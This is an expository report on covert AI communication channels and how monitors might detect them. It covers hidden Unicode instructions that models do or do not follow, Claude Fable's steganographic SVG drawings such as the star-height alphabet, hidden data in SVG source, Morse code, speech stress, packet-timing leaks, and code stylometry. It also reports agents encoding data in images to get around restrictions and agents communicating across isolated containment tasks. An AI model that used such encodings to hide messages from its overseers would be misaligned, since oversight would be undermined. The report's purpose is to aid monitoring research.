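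A tokenizer's vocabulary may lack rare characters. Many tokenizers break such a character into its bytes, the 8-bit units in which computers store text, and their vocabularies have an entry for each of the 256 possible bytes. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) explains that this technique, called byte fallback, lets a tokenizer encode any input without replacing characters with an "unknown" marker. Of 14 common tokenizers that Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) examined in *TokSuite*, 12 kept zero-width characters. The other two, from the models mBERT and XGLM, removed them or replaced them with standard equivalents.

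A model can receive hidden characters without being able to decode them, or without acting on what they spell. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, tested this with 30 trivia questions, each containing an invisible instruction to give a wrong answer. Five models produced 8,308 answers under various conditions. With no hints and no tools, they followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1% of the time. Being able to run Python code made little difference by itself, with rates between 0 and 11%. When the models had both the code tool and an explanation of the encoding, the highest rates were 98% to 100%.

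The type of character also mattered. With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions in zero-width characters and almost none in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed all the instructions in tag characters and 48% to 68% of those in zero-width characters. Graves suspects that differences in tokenizers or training data are responsible but did not test this.

Aiersilan and colleagues found much higher compliance without any hint. They built a tool that lets a teacher hide an instruction in an assignment. If a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot that follows the instruction, the answer will include a short reminder about honest work and a telltale phrase at the end. In tests through July 2026, models from the Claude, Gemini and Grok families added the phrase every time. GPT-5 never did, probably because OpenAI removes tag characters before they reach the model.

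These results conflict less than they appear to. Graves counted a success only when the model gave the hidden answer and left out the visible one, so the model had to abandon the user's question. A chatbot writing a student's essay can complete the essay and still add a phrase at the end. The low rates in the trivia test therefore show that hidden text rarely overrode a visible request in those models, not that it has no effect.

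Llama 3 also did not follow the teachers' instruction. Aiersilan and colleagues attribute this to its tokenizer, which they believe loses the tag characters. That is doubtful, because *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) classifies the tokenizer as byte-level, meaning that it builds tokens from bytes and can represent any character. It seems more likely that the hosting service removed the tag characters, or that the model received their bytes but could not interpret them.

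In August 2026 Aiersilan and colleagues added a visible request that contradicted the hidden instruction, asking for an answer with no reminders or closing lines. Grok 4.5 still followed the hidden instruction in five of six trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all six. Claude Opus 5, which they tested without the visible request, told the user that the message contained hidden instructions, summarised them and did not carry them out. A model that does this reliably would be a useful monitor, since it can read characters that its user cannot see.

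### What models write

Models sometimes write unusual characters unprompted. In April 2025 the education company Rumi reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were leaving narrow no-break spaces in long answers. These look like ordinary spaces and survive pasting into Google Docs, and people took them for a hidden watermark. OpenAI said they were a side effect of training. Typists and publishers use the same character, for example, to keep a number and its unit on one line, so a model could have learned it from normal text. One test for a hidden message would be whether the spaces appear in the same contexts whatever the topic. If they did, their placement could encode very little.

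Further training can teach a model to reproduce invisible sequences exactly. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to let writers prove that a company trained a model on their work. The researchers put invisible characters into documents in matching pairs, a cue and a reply, and trained two small open models on collections that included these documents. They then gave a model a passage containing the cue and checked whether it wrote the reply. With only 40 marked documents, 4% of the collection, the models wrote the reply at rates above 28% per document. The reply was 12 characters long, each from a set of 121, which amounts to about 83 bits, far too many to match by luck.

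The full test identified 96.7% of the cases in which a model had trained on marked text, with no false alarms. The marks also survived six standard pipelines for cleaning training data. The two models, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, date from 2023. They were copying a pattern from their training text, which does not require recognizing that the pattern is hidden or having any use for it.

To send a new message in ordinary punctuation, a model has to follow a code while also writing something sensible. *Scales of AI Covert Communication*, a project by Ding, Engels and Yang for an MIT course, set this task for several copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash. One copy suggested codes and revised them after each round, a second hid a number in a summary of *Moby-Dick*, a third tried to recover the number, and a fourth looked for signs of a hidden message. The receiver recovered a one-bit message 91% of the time,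 but success fell steadily as the message grew. Codes based on letter or word frequencies did worse than those based on formatting or wording, partly because the model miscounted. Gemini 2.0 Flash is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

In the same project, the open model Gemma 3 27B proposed a code based on the comma before "and". The sender would include the comma in every list of the summary to send a 0 and omit it from every list to send a 1. The summary would contain at least three lists, so the receiver could still read the bit after missing one of them. Repeating the bit in every list uses up most of the code's capacity, but it keeps the punctuation consistent, unlike putting full stops after some list items and not others. A character scan would find nothing, and an editor would see an ordinary house style. Each summary carries a single bit, but a model that writes hundreds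 of documents a day could send one in each.

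## Messages in pictures that a model draws with code

Drawings give a sender much more freedom to encode a message than punctuation does. A list looks careless if only some of its items end in a full stop, but nobody expects the roofs of a city or the stars in a night sky to follow a rule. A language model can draw by writing SVG code, which a browser then renders, or turns into the picture that people see.

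Even a tiny drawing involves many exact decisions. *SVG Steganography* (Ullrich, 2025) prints the code for a small house used as a website's "home" button. The house is a single outline, described by fifteen numbers, in a frame 24 units wide and 24 high. The outline starts at the foot of the doorway, 10 units from the left edge and 20 from the top, and the tip of the roof is 12 across and 3 down. Changing that 3 to 3.2 would lower the tip by less than a hundredth of the frame's height, which is too little for anyone to see on the button, though anyone reading the code could find the change.

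A model that writes SVG code can itself set every position, height, angle and colour in a picture. But with many image generators, a language model only supplies a description, and another system produces the pixels.

Until recently, pictures that models drew with code looked too crude to pass for ordinary illustrations. In *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting*, Willison (2026) compared how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its GPT-5.6 models drew a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG. The best pelican from GPT-5.6 Sol was still a collection of abstract shapes, and all of Astra's looked better, including one that cost less than ten cents. Below its highest effort setting, however, Astra did not reliably put the bird's legs on both sides of the bicycle frame, so an oddly placed shape in a model's drawing may still be just a mistake.

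Models can also use this control to make differences that are visible but hard to notice. *Hiding Figures* asked Claude Fable 5 for two drawings, one made of a single curve and the other of two curves, that nobody could tell apart without tracing the lines. The model needed three rounds to produce a pair that worked.

### Fifty messages in fifty pictures

In *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*, Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1, at its maximum reasoning effort, 50 short messages and asked it to hide each one in an SVG picture. According to Dellinger (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars*, they asked for an ordinary-looking image with a secret message and let Fable choose the method. The researchers then showed Fable a screenshot of each picture in a new session, without the SVG code or any explanation of the encoding, and asked whether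 it contained a message and, if so, what it was.

Fable's methods fell into five families, all of which used a separate visual element for each letter. In 33 of the 50 pictures, Fable drew a row of similar objects whose heights encoded the letters, with taller objects standing for later letters of the alphabet. Of these 33 pictures, 23 showed a city skyline at night, in which each building was a letter and the message ran from left to right. The moon, the stars and everything else in the scene were not part of the message. Other families used the tilt of objects or their fill colours.

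Fable chose the same scene, a skyline, almost half the time, although it could have drawn anything. One plausible reason is that a reader without a key has to guess the code, so it makes sense to pick an obvious one, much as two people who forgot to agree on a meeting place might both go to the main station. A skyline also suits the purpose because real buildings have uneven heights, so the jagged row of roofs that random letters produce looks like an ordinary city.

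The fill-colour method is compact, but its messages are hard to find. A colour on a screen consists of a red, a green and a blue value, each from 0 to 255. UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, gives each plain English letter a number in the same range, so one colour can hold three letters. For example, red 84, green 72 and blue 69 make a dull brown that spells THE. Kezin and colleagues published one picture from each family, and a new session of Fable decoded all of them except the one with UTF-8 fill colours. A screenshot normally keeps flat colours intact, so the numbers were probably still there. The session would have had to try reading the colours as text and then measure them exactly, since a red value of 85 instead of 84 turns the T into a U.

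Fable recovered the messages in 39 of the 50 pictures (78%), and GPT-6 Astra recovered 44 (88%). Loupia (2026) makes clear in *Une IA d’Anthropic cache un message dans les étoiles* that Fable also drew the pictures Astra read. The difference between their scores may be due to chance. The evidence for a real difference would be strongest if Astra solved every picture that Fable solved and five more. Even then, if each model was equally likely to be the one that solved each of those five, the same model would solve all five about once in 16 tries.

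More importantly, a model from another company could read the pictures, so the codes did not rely on a private convention shared only by copies of one model. Because both models recovered most of the messages without being told the code, the pictures barely count as steganographic in Anwar and colleagues' sense. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use one model to check another's drawings.

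### When the conditions favour the reader

These scores come from a test in which the researchers told the models to hide a message, so they show that the models can do this, but not that they tend to do it unasked. Dellinger does connect the study with the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents encoded information in images to get around restrictions.

The readers were told to look for a message. Without that instruction they might well have missed it, since one user of X needed leading prompts to get Fable and Astra to find the message in a published example. All 50 pictures contained a message, so the recovery rates do not measure how often either model would report one in a picture that had none.

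The readers could also run Python programs, so they didn't have to judge positions by eye. A short program can find every bright dot in a picture and list its position to the nearest pixel. Tools seem to help Fable 5.1 a lot with visual work in general. According to *Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 Capabilities*, the model scored 43% without tools and 86% with them on the Chartography benchmark, and 44% and 84% on BenchCAD Vision2Code. A monitoring model that only looks at a picture would probably recover fewer messages than the readers in this study.

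The researchers also had Astra hide messages, and it preferred other methods, including Morse code and acrostics. An acrostic needs words, so a picture that uses one has to contain lettering, such as a shop sign or a list of labels. If the lettering is stored as text, it will reach a text-only monitor. Morse code can be drawn with long and short shapes alone, but it needs more of them than a height code does.

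### The alphabet in the stars

The best-known picture from the study shows the moon and stars over a lake surrounded by mountains. It hides the sentence THE MONSTER ACTS ON THE MOONSHINE MODULE, which has 40 characters including spaces, in the vertical positions of 40 stars. The co-author Bryan Chan published the decoding rule. The scale runs downwards, with 30 standing for a space, 35 for A, 40 for B and so on in steps of five. If *k* is a letter's place in the alphabet, and a space counts as 0, its star is at

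30 + 5*k*.

T is the 20th letter, so the first star is at 30 + 5 × 20 = 130. H is the 8th letter and E is the 5th, so the next two stars are at 70 and 55. The fourth star is at 30, for the space. A reader decodes the message from left to right by subtracting 30 from each position and dividing by five.

Each star has 27 options, so the capacity is

40 × log₂(27) ≈ 190 bits,

almost nine times that of Genius's 22 apostrophes. The sentence itself contains less information than this, because English letters are partly predictable. The same sentence in Morse code would take 80 dots and dashes, plus some way of marking the gaps between letters. Morse marks only have to be recognisably long or short, however, whereas a reader has to place each star on one of 27 levels.

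Fable could have fitted more information into the same sky. There are 131 whole-number positions from 30 to 160 (where Z would be), and a star that could take any of them would carry about 7 bits instead of 4.8, raising the total to 281 bits. But spacing the letters five units apart protects the message from measurement errors, since a reader who is off by two units still gets the right letter after rounding. If one unit is one pixel in the original and somebody shrinks the picture to a quarter of its width and height, neighbouring letters are only 1.25 pixels apart, and the reader has to locate each star to within about 0.6 of a pixel.

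These regular steps also make the code easier to detect. The 40 stars occupy only 15 different levels, all of them multiples of five. Six stars share the top level, one for each space, and the levels for E and O hold five stars each. None of this proves much by itself, because anyone who writes coordinates by hand may use round numbers, but it suggests an alphabet to a reader already looking for one. If the reader mistakes the top level for A, every letter comes out one place too late in the alphabet and the result is nonsense, but there are only 27 starting points to try.

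Once someone finds the rule, there is very little doubt that it is correct, because forty stars scattered at random would almost never spell seven English words under such a simple rule.

### Signals in the source and signals in the picture

The star message is present in both the SVG code and the rendered picture. It is easier to read in the code, where the positions are already numbers. A monitor that extracts only the words from the file misses the message, because the picture contains no words.

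SVG code can also hold information that never appears on screen. It may include comments, which browsers ignore, and names for groups of shapes. A shape may be outside the frame, hidden behind a larger shape, or completely transparent. The code can give the same position as 12 or 12.0, and list a circle's colour before or after its size. Many of these features are normal. Drawing programs leave comments and group names in their files, and an illustrator who moves an unwanted tree out of the frame may forget to delete it.

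Ullrich describes a less obvious case, in which the code draws a straight line as two shorter lines that meet end to end. The line looks the same wherever they meet, so the choice of meeting point can carry information. If the sender and the receiver agree on 256 possible points, each line carries log₂(256) = 8 bits. Because SVG positions can include decimal fractions, Ullrich thinks 16 bits per line would also be feasible. Forty lines would then carry 640 bits, more than three times as much as the forty stars. Someone inspecting the code could notice an unusual number of lines that continue one another, and software that tidies SVG files may rejoin them.

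Kezin and colleagues gave the readers screenshots in their main test, so the recovery rates measure only signals that survived rendering. They do not measure how much Fable could pass to a program that opens the file itself, as could realistically happen when one AI agent sends another a drawing. A checker who looks only at the picture will miss comments and split lines in the code. Deleting these would still leave any message carried by the positions of the stars. Converting the SVG to an ordinary image removes everything that exists only in the source, but makes the drawing harder to edit.

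Files in other formats can also contain something that the final picture doesn't show. Some JPEG files store a rough version of a photograph first, so that people with slow connections can see something before the rest arrives. *Exploring Hidden JPEG Features* (Cockfield, 2026) describes a project that used this feature to load one picture first and then replace it with an unrelated one. Someone who looks only after the file has finished loading sees the second picture and has no reason to suspect there was another.

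### Hiding data in the pixels of a photograph

Most earlier work on hiding messages in images used photographs. A digital photograph is a bitmap, a grid of pixels that each have a red, green and blue value. Changing one of these values by 1 alters the colour too little for anyone to see, so each value can carry one bit by being odd or even. A photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has 3 million values and can hold 3 million bits, nearly 16,000 times the capacity of the stars.

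This method is vulnerable to image compression, which exploits the same limits of human sight. To save space, JPEG often gives neighbouring pixels of nearly the same colour one shared colour. If two neighbours have red values of 200 and 201, and compression makes both 200, the bit hidden in the second is lost. Ullrich shows a photograph of a dog that looks the same at a glance after compression from 130 to about 23 kilobytes, but he notes that such compression would erase a hidden message.

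A message in the heights of stars or buildings is much shorter but harder to destroy. Compression may blur a star's edges, but it doesn't move the star up or down by five pixels. The message would normally survive a screenshot and moderate resizing, but redrawing the sky by eye would destroy it.

The two methods also leave different traces of how the sender made the picture. To change 3 million pixel values, a language model would write a program rather than list them one by one, and a monitor that reads the model's actions could find that program. In an SVG drawing, the numbers that position the stars also carry the message, so there may be no separate step for a monitor to notice unless the model mentions the encoding in its written reasoning.

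### A playing card read from raw numbers

The tools a model uses to decode a message can also leave evidence. The models that decoded Fable's pictures could run Python, and a program that measures star heights is easy to recognise if anyone checks. A model that could measure them without a program would be harder to monitor.

Eam and Skye (2026), in *What Did Astra See?*, found that GPT-6 Astra can do at least some visual work of this kind. They were following up a report that Astra had drawn the maze of a small Pac-Man game after seeing only the weights, the internal numbers, of a network trained to play it. For their own test, they reduced a Wikipedia picture of the jack of spades to 100 by 150 pixels and wrote its red, green and blue values into a text file as one row of 45,000 numbers. They left out the header, which gives an image's width and height, and did not mention playing cards.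 Astra could read the file but not use any other tool.

Astra identified the numbers as bitmap data. When asked what the image might be, its best guess was a playing card, "probably the Jack of Spades". It described a white background, a rounded grey border, black corner markings and a coloured figure repeated upside down in the lower half. It said it was more confident that the image was a card than about the rank and suit.

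The missing width makes this harder. In a picture 100 pixels wide, the pixel directly below the first one comes 300 numbers later. A reader who assumes a width of 94 will shift each row six pixels further out of line than the one above, turning the card's upright edges into slanting stripes. Astra might have tried 100 because it is a round number, so Eam and Skye repeated the test with a version squashed to 94 pixels wide. Astra again named the jack of spades. It may have found the width from the grey border, which recurs at a regular interval, but its method isn't clear from the answers.

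Models usually receive a picture through an encoder, a component that converts it into the same kind of internal numbers that the model uses for words. Astra understood the card from a text file, so it must be able to work out some of a picture's layout without an encoder. Eam and Skye worry about oversight, because when a model does work inside its network, a monitor can read only the answer.

The test involved only one card, whose standard design was very probably in Astra's training data. A few strong clues, such as the border and the upside-down figure, might be enough to recognise it. Identifying one card out of 52 takes less than 6 bits of information, whereas reading the star message requires locating 40 separate dots correctly, with no familiar image to help. Astra's success with the card is therefore weak evidence that it could decode Fable's pictures from their pixels without tools.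 Decoding the SVG file would be easier because it lists the positions 130, 70, 55 and 30 as text. A model that guessed the rule would only need to subtract and divide, which current models can easily do without running a program.

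## Rhythm, speech and the timing of delivery

Sounds can spell out letters by how long they last, much as the stars in Fable's night sky did by their height. Morse code relies only on duration, so it can be sent with any signal that a sender can switch on and off, such as a tone or a lamp. Jeremiah Denton sent it by blinking.

### A code made of durations

The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, sets the standard timing in *International Morse code* (2004), with every length measured in dots. A dash lasts three dots. The silence between two marks in the same letter lasts one dot, the silence between letters three, and the silence between words seven.

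Take the word TEN. T is a dash, E is a dot, and N is a dash followed by a dot. With 1 for each unit of sound and 0 for each unit of silence, the word is

111 000 1 000 111 0 1,

which lasts 3 + 3 + 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 15 units. Operators measure speed with the word PARIS, which takes 50 units including the gap after it. Twenty words a minute is therefore 1,000 units a minute, or 60 milliseconds per unit, and TEN takes 900 milliseconds. At that speed, the sentence about the monster and the moonshine module would take 321 units, or just over 19 seconds.

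In Morse code, the gaps keep the letters apart, and Genius's apostrophes lacked them. If every gap in TEN lasts one unit, its four marks take 11 units and spell C.

Morse also tolerates imprecise timing. A listener only has to tell one unit from three, so at 20 words a minute a dot can run almost 60 milliseconds too long before it is closer to a dash. Slowing down a recording stretches every length in proportion, so the message stays readable.

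### The same pattern in drums, verse and shapes

A drum stroke ends almost at once, so a drummer needs another way to distinguish dots from dashes, such as a snare drum for one and a bass drum for the other. If one Morse unit is a sixteenth note, a quarter of a beat, TEN happens to fill 15 of the 16 sixteenth notes in a four-beat bar. But seven silent units must come before the next word, so it starts between two beats of the second bar.

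Tempo also limits how fast a song can carry Morse code. At 100 beats a minute, a sixteenth note lasts 150 milliseconds, so if each dot is a sixteenth note, the song carries only eight words a minute. To reach 20, it would have to run at 250 beats a minute. Schneier quotes the producer Carlos Portela, who worked on the song for the Colombian hostages, as complaining that "Morse code is not a musical beat". His team spent weeks lining the code up with the rhythm, using music software that gave each instrument its own track.

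A line of verse can carry a message in Morse code, with stressed syllables as dashes, unstressed syllables as dots, and each word as one letter. "Bring the water" then spells TEN. The scheme is awkward because O is three dashes, and very few English words have three stressed syllables in a row. A regular metre also repeats one pattern, so it carries almost no information. Unlike drumming, verse keeps the signal in the text, where anyone with a pronouncing dictionary can recover it.

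A picture can show duration as width, as in a row of long and short bricks, and GPT-6 Astra put Morse code in some of its drawings.

All these versions are prone to false readings. Every pattern of one, two or three Morse marks is a letter, and so are 12 of the 16 patterns of four marks. Almost any short run of long and short notes will therefore spell something. Beethoven's Fifth Symphony opens with three short notes and a long one, which is the letter V, but he finished it in 1808, and ITU dates the use of Morse code from 1844. A rhythm is good evidence of a message only if it is long enough to spell words.

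There is little evidence about AI models and coded rhythm. People composed the Colombian song, so it shows that a code can fit into pop music, but not that a model would put one in a tune without being asked.

### What a transcript of speech leaves out

Linguists call the rhythm and melody of speech prosody. It includes stress, pauses and the rise and fall of the voice, and it can reverse what a sentence claims. Suppose a voice assistant says, "The backup should have finished." If it speaks evenly, the listener will assume that the backup has probably finished, but if it stresses "should", the listener will suspect that something went wrong.

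A pause can also change what a sentence means. "No changes were made" means the opposite if the speaker pauses after "no". A careful transcriber would mark that pause with a comma, but ordinary punctuation has no mark for a stressed "should", or for the flat tone that turns "that went well" into a complaint. These claims are open, since any fluent listener can hear them, but a monitor that receives only the transcript can't detect them.

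According to *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), a paper on automated ratings of artificial speech, speakers stress a word by making it higher, louder and longer. They group words into phrases with changes of pitch, pauses and a lengthened last syllable. Without a break after "bites", the sentence "When the dog bites the man screams" sounds as if the dog is biting the man, until the last word rules out that reading.

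### How well models understand stress

*StressTest* (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025) measures whether models that take in sound directly can understand stress in speech. One example is "I didn't say she stole the money." Stress on "I" suggests somebody else said it, and stress on "she" suggests another thief. If the speaker can stress any one of the seven words, the choice carries up to log₂(7) ≈ 2.8 bits, none of which appear in the transcript.

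For the main test, a professional actor recorded each sentence with at least two stress patterns. Models heard one recording at a time and chose between two meanings, so guessing would score about 50%. People got 92.6% right on a sample of 100 recordings. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77.5%, gpt-4o-audio 68.8% and Qwen3-Omni 64.6%. The other five existing models scored between 49.5% and 56.8%, little or no better than guessing. On a second set of recordings with four speakers, Gemini's score fell to 72.7%.

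Even Gemini was poor at identifying which words the actor had stressed. It found about 75% of them, but only 36% of the words it marked were stressed. It may have chosen the right meaning so often because the two possible answers gave it clues about which words to listen for.

The models could be failing to detect stress or failing to use it. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) tested this in four audio models. The researchers trained probes, simple programs that try to read one property from a model's internal numbers, on the part of each model that processes sound. In three models, the probes could recover both intonation and emotional tone from what reached the language model. The fourth, Phi-4, preserved intonation but did worse on other recordings. This suggests that the language model mostly receives the information but makes too little use of it.

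Yosha and colleagues found similar evidence. They trained an open model, Qwen2-Audio, on about 17,000 artificial recordings in which stress changed the meaning. Its score rose from 53.2% to 78.4% even when they left its sound-processing part unchanged, so that part must already have been passing on a good deal of information about stress. Their final version, in which they trained that part too, reached 86.2%.

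However, a monitor does not necessarily have to listen to the audio. Yosha and colleagues also gave GPT-4o only a written transcript with the stressed words marked, and it scored 86.2%. When a separate program produced both the transcript and the marks from the recording, GPT-4o scored 83.4%, which is better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the audio. At least for stress, transcripts lose meaning because people choose not to write it down. Someone who checks spoken answers by reading could recover much of that meaning by having the stressed words marked.

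Audio models have trouble identifying prominent pauses in speech. In *Diagnose, Then Refine* (2026), professional annotators marked the prominent stresses and pauses in 200 pairs of recordings, each with a neutral and an expressive version. Gemini 3 Pro did best of the several audio models given the same task, but its F1 score for pauses was only 0.532. F1 combines the share of real pauses that a model finds with the share of its marks that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. A monitor could instead use a simple program to measure every silence in a recording to the millisecond, but it would still have to judge which ones matter.

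### How well models produce stress

There is less evidence about how well AI voices place stress. Yosha and colleagues made their training recordings with OpenAI's text-to-speech system and found that it usually stressed a word marked with asterisks, but often stressed the wrong word or none at all. Only about 4,500 of the 17,000 recordings passed an automatic check, although the checking program makes mistakes too. *Knowing What to Stress* (2026) introduces a benchmark for a harder task, in which the speech system must work out from the context which word to stress.

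In a system built this way, one model writes the words and another program speaks them. A misleading stress may then come from a program that has no information about whether the backup finished, so odd emphasis in an AI voice is weak evidence of an intention to mislead, even when the listener draws the wrong conclusion. The asterisks, however, are in the text that the first model writes, so a monitor can detect them there but not in a transcript of the finished recording.

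### The pace at which an answer arrives

Written answers have timing too, because chatbots usually stream them, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text from anyone watching the network, but not the sizes of the packets or when they arrive.

The sizes give away a lot because the usual encryption adds a fixed amount to whatever it protects:

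encrypted size = original size + constant.

A token with seven letters therefore makes a packet three bytes larger than a token with four. In 2024 Weiss and colleagues used sequences of token lengths to reconstruct the likely wording of answers. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, inferred the topic of a conversation from the rhythm of delivery, because some systems produce predictable tokens faster than surprising ones. Another group found that the total time could indicate which language a model was translating into, because the same text takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

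In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how well an eavesdropper, such as an internet provider, a government or somebody on the same café Wi-Fi, could pick out one topic using packet sizes and timing together. The topic was whether money laundering is legal. The researchers wrote 100 versions of the question with the help of a language model and put each to a chatbot 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, for up to 21,716 queries to each of 28 models. They inserted extra spaces at random so that the chatbot's provider could not speed up an answer by reusing an earlier one.

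They then trained three kinds of classifier, which are programs that sort examples into categories, to recognise the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing, so the classifiers could not succeed by memorising particular questions.

The researchers scored each classifier on how well it found the target conversations without false alarms. A perfect score was 100%, and they put random guessing at 50%. The best classifier scored 98% or more against 13 of the 28 models. (The paper's text gives 17, but its results table has 13.) Amazon's Nova Lite leaked least, at 71.2%.

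Timing contributed much less than packet size for most models. Against Mistral Large, packet sizes alone gave a score of 100%, while timing alone gave at most 64.3%. Timing did better than size against Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 83.4% compared to 78.5%. That model sent about 18 tokens at a time, and grouping tokens obscures their individual lengths.

### How reliable the eavesdropper would be

A real eavesdropper would encounter far more unrelated conversations than conversations on the target topic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a case with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, the classifier could find 20% of the money laundering conversations with 100% precision, meaning that it flagged no unrelated ones.

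This figure is less secure than it looks. When the classifier had to find half of the target conversations, its precision against four of those models dropped from 100% to 10.5%. A single false alarm would explain the drop. One mistake in about 2,340 test conversations becomes 4.27 mistakes when scaled up to 10,000, and

0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27) ≈ 10.5%.

A single mistake in the test lowers the projected precision from 100% to 10.5%, and the test was too small to produce any figure in between. An eavesdropper who watched millions of conversations might well flag mostly innocent people. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the study, acknowledges that the precision figures are projections, which depend on how much data the researchers collected and how varied it was. The study also covered only one topic.

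However, the classifiers improved with more training data, and the researchers studied single questions rather than long conversations. An eavesdropper could also wait until a classifier had flagged the same person several times. The basic finding that encrypted traffic reveals something about the topic does not depend on the projection.

### What the providers changed

The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft added a field of random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer, so that the size of a packet no longer reveals the length of the token. Mistral added a field with a similar effect. Some other providers declined to change anything, and several had not replied by November 2025.

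McDonald and Bar Or tested this defence on GPT-4o mini, as hosted by Microsoft, and the classifier's score fell from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical even though the drop seems small, and results from the main experiment are consistent with that. There, the same model without the fix scored 93.4%, and a classifier that tried to find 10% of the target conversations had a projected precision of 2.3%, so about 42 of every 43 people it flagged would have been asking about something else.

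Two other defences had similar effects on the OpenAI-hosted version of GPT-4o mini. Sending tokens in groups of five lowered the score from 98.2% to 94.8%, though most other models benefited much more. Adding fake packets at random moments lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%, but typically doubles or triples the traffic. Padding every packet to the same size and sending packets at a constant rate would protect users better, but would slow answers and use more data.

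### Why Whisper Leak is not a message from the model

Whisper Leak is a side channel, like the slowdown that reveals the length of a file. The packet sizes depend on the lengths of the tokens, and the arrival times depend on how fast the provider's computers produce the tokens. Nobody set the sizes or times to convey information, and neither the provider nor the user wants an outsider to learn the topic. The eavesdropper had no agreed decoding rule and relied on patterns that a classifier found in thousands of examples.

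To use packet timing as a covert channel, a model would need to control it. A chatbot normally can't, because the provider's software determines when each packet leaves. The model could influence packet sizes by choosing longer or shorter words, but then the message would also be in the wording. Any pattern in the arrival times would be lost once someone saved the answer as text.

Agents that run their own programs have more control over the computers they work on. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that agents the company had set to test its containment managed to communicate across isolated tasks. Pinheiro's *When AI Finds a Way Through the Walls* (2026) describes two of them exchanging data between separate virtual machines (simulated computers). The agents sent this data deliberately, so they had a covert channel, but they were also doing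 the job OpenAI had given them.

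## Information in the structure of program code

Programmers can write almost any program in many ways without changing what it does. They can rename a variable (a named place for storing a value) if they rename it everywhere. They can swap two statements if neither depends on the other, write a repeated step as a `for` loop or a `while` loop, and arrange the code on the page mostly as they like. An AI model makes the same kinds of choices when it writes code.

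Take a program with five functions, which are named blocks of code that other parts of the program can use. Many languages allow functions to appear in any order. There are then five options for the first place, four for the second and so on, which makes

5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 arrangements,

or log₂(120) ≈ 6.9 bits. Twenty functions could carry about 61 bits. The receiver needs some way to number the arrangements, such as comparing the order in the file with the alphabetical order of the functions' names. Programmers usually keep related functions together, so an order that looks natural carries less.

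The choices within a single function also add up. *RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a seven-line example that sums the even numbers at every second position in a list. If each of its four variables could have any of eight sensible names, the names carry 4 × log₂(8) = 12 bits. The loop can be a `for` or a `while`, there are two common ways to test whether a number is even, and the running total can grow by `sum += x` or `sum = sum + x`. These three choices add one bit each, for a total of 15 bits, or 32,768 possible versions of the function.

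Source code is text, so a text-only monitor receives all of these choices, whereas it would miss the height of a star or the stress on a spoken word. But all 32,768 versions pass the same tests, so a reviewer who only checks whether the function works has no reason to prefer one.

### What a formatter removes

Many software teams run an automatic formatter, a program that rewrites code in one standard layout. According to *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code* (2022), common formatters such as clang-format and GNU indent remove most differences in layout, including the choice of tabs or spaces at the start of a line, the depth of indentation, and whether an opening brace gets its own line. Running a formatter therefore erases a message carried by the layout.

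A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor, typically begins by building an abstract syntax tree. *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (2026) defines this as a hierarchy in which each node corresponds to a language construct. A `while` loop, for example, is one node, with its condition and contents on branches below it and the variable names at the tips. The tree does not include spacing or comments.

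A formatter changes a program's text but normally leaves its syntax tree unchanged. It therefore preserves the names, the order of the functions, the type of loop and the way the total grows, along with all 15 bits they carry in the seven-line example. It also copies the comments across.

Normalising the rest is much harder. A tool could rename every variable to `v1`, `v2` and so on, but people would struggle to read the result. Changing one node of the tree may require changes in several other places, and a mistake in any of them could break the program.

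### Style that identifies the author

Programmers unintentionally reveal a lot through the choices they make when writing code. Code stylometry measures programming style, often to identify who wrote a program. *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015) applied it to Google Code Jam, a contest in which everybody solves the same problems, so differences between the entries reflect the programmers more than the tasks.

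The classifier was trained on eight solutions by each of 250 programmers, then tested on identifying who wrote a ninth solution, which was for a problem it had not seen. It was right about 95% of the time, and 98% of the time on a mixture of problems from different years. With 1,600 programmers, it was right 92.8% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 94%), compared with 1 in 1,600 for random guessing.

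Layout contributed very little to identifying a program's author. The researchers started with about 120,000 measurements of each program and found 928 that were especially useful. Of these, only 1% concerned layout, 44% came from the syntax tree, and the rest were lexical, such as how often a programmer used a particular name or keyword. In a group of 62 programmers, the syntax tree measurements alone identified the author 96% of the time, compared with 89% for all the other measurements combined.

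A commercial tool that replaced names and comments and removed spaces made almost no difference to accuracy in a group of 20. A more drastic tool, which turns each function into a small interpreter running its own code, cut accuracy from 96% to 67%. It also made the programs unreadable and nine times slower.

AI models also have recognisable coding styles. In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) had each of 20 models write ten programs for each of 250 tasks, for a total of 50,000 programs. Their best classifier correctly identified which model wrote a program 95.8% of the time among five models from the GPT family, 94.6% among ten models and 88.5% among all twenty. In a faster and slightly less accurate training run, its accuracy among all twenty was 86.0% on the original code and 83.6% after a tool had shortened the names in the code.

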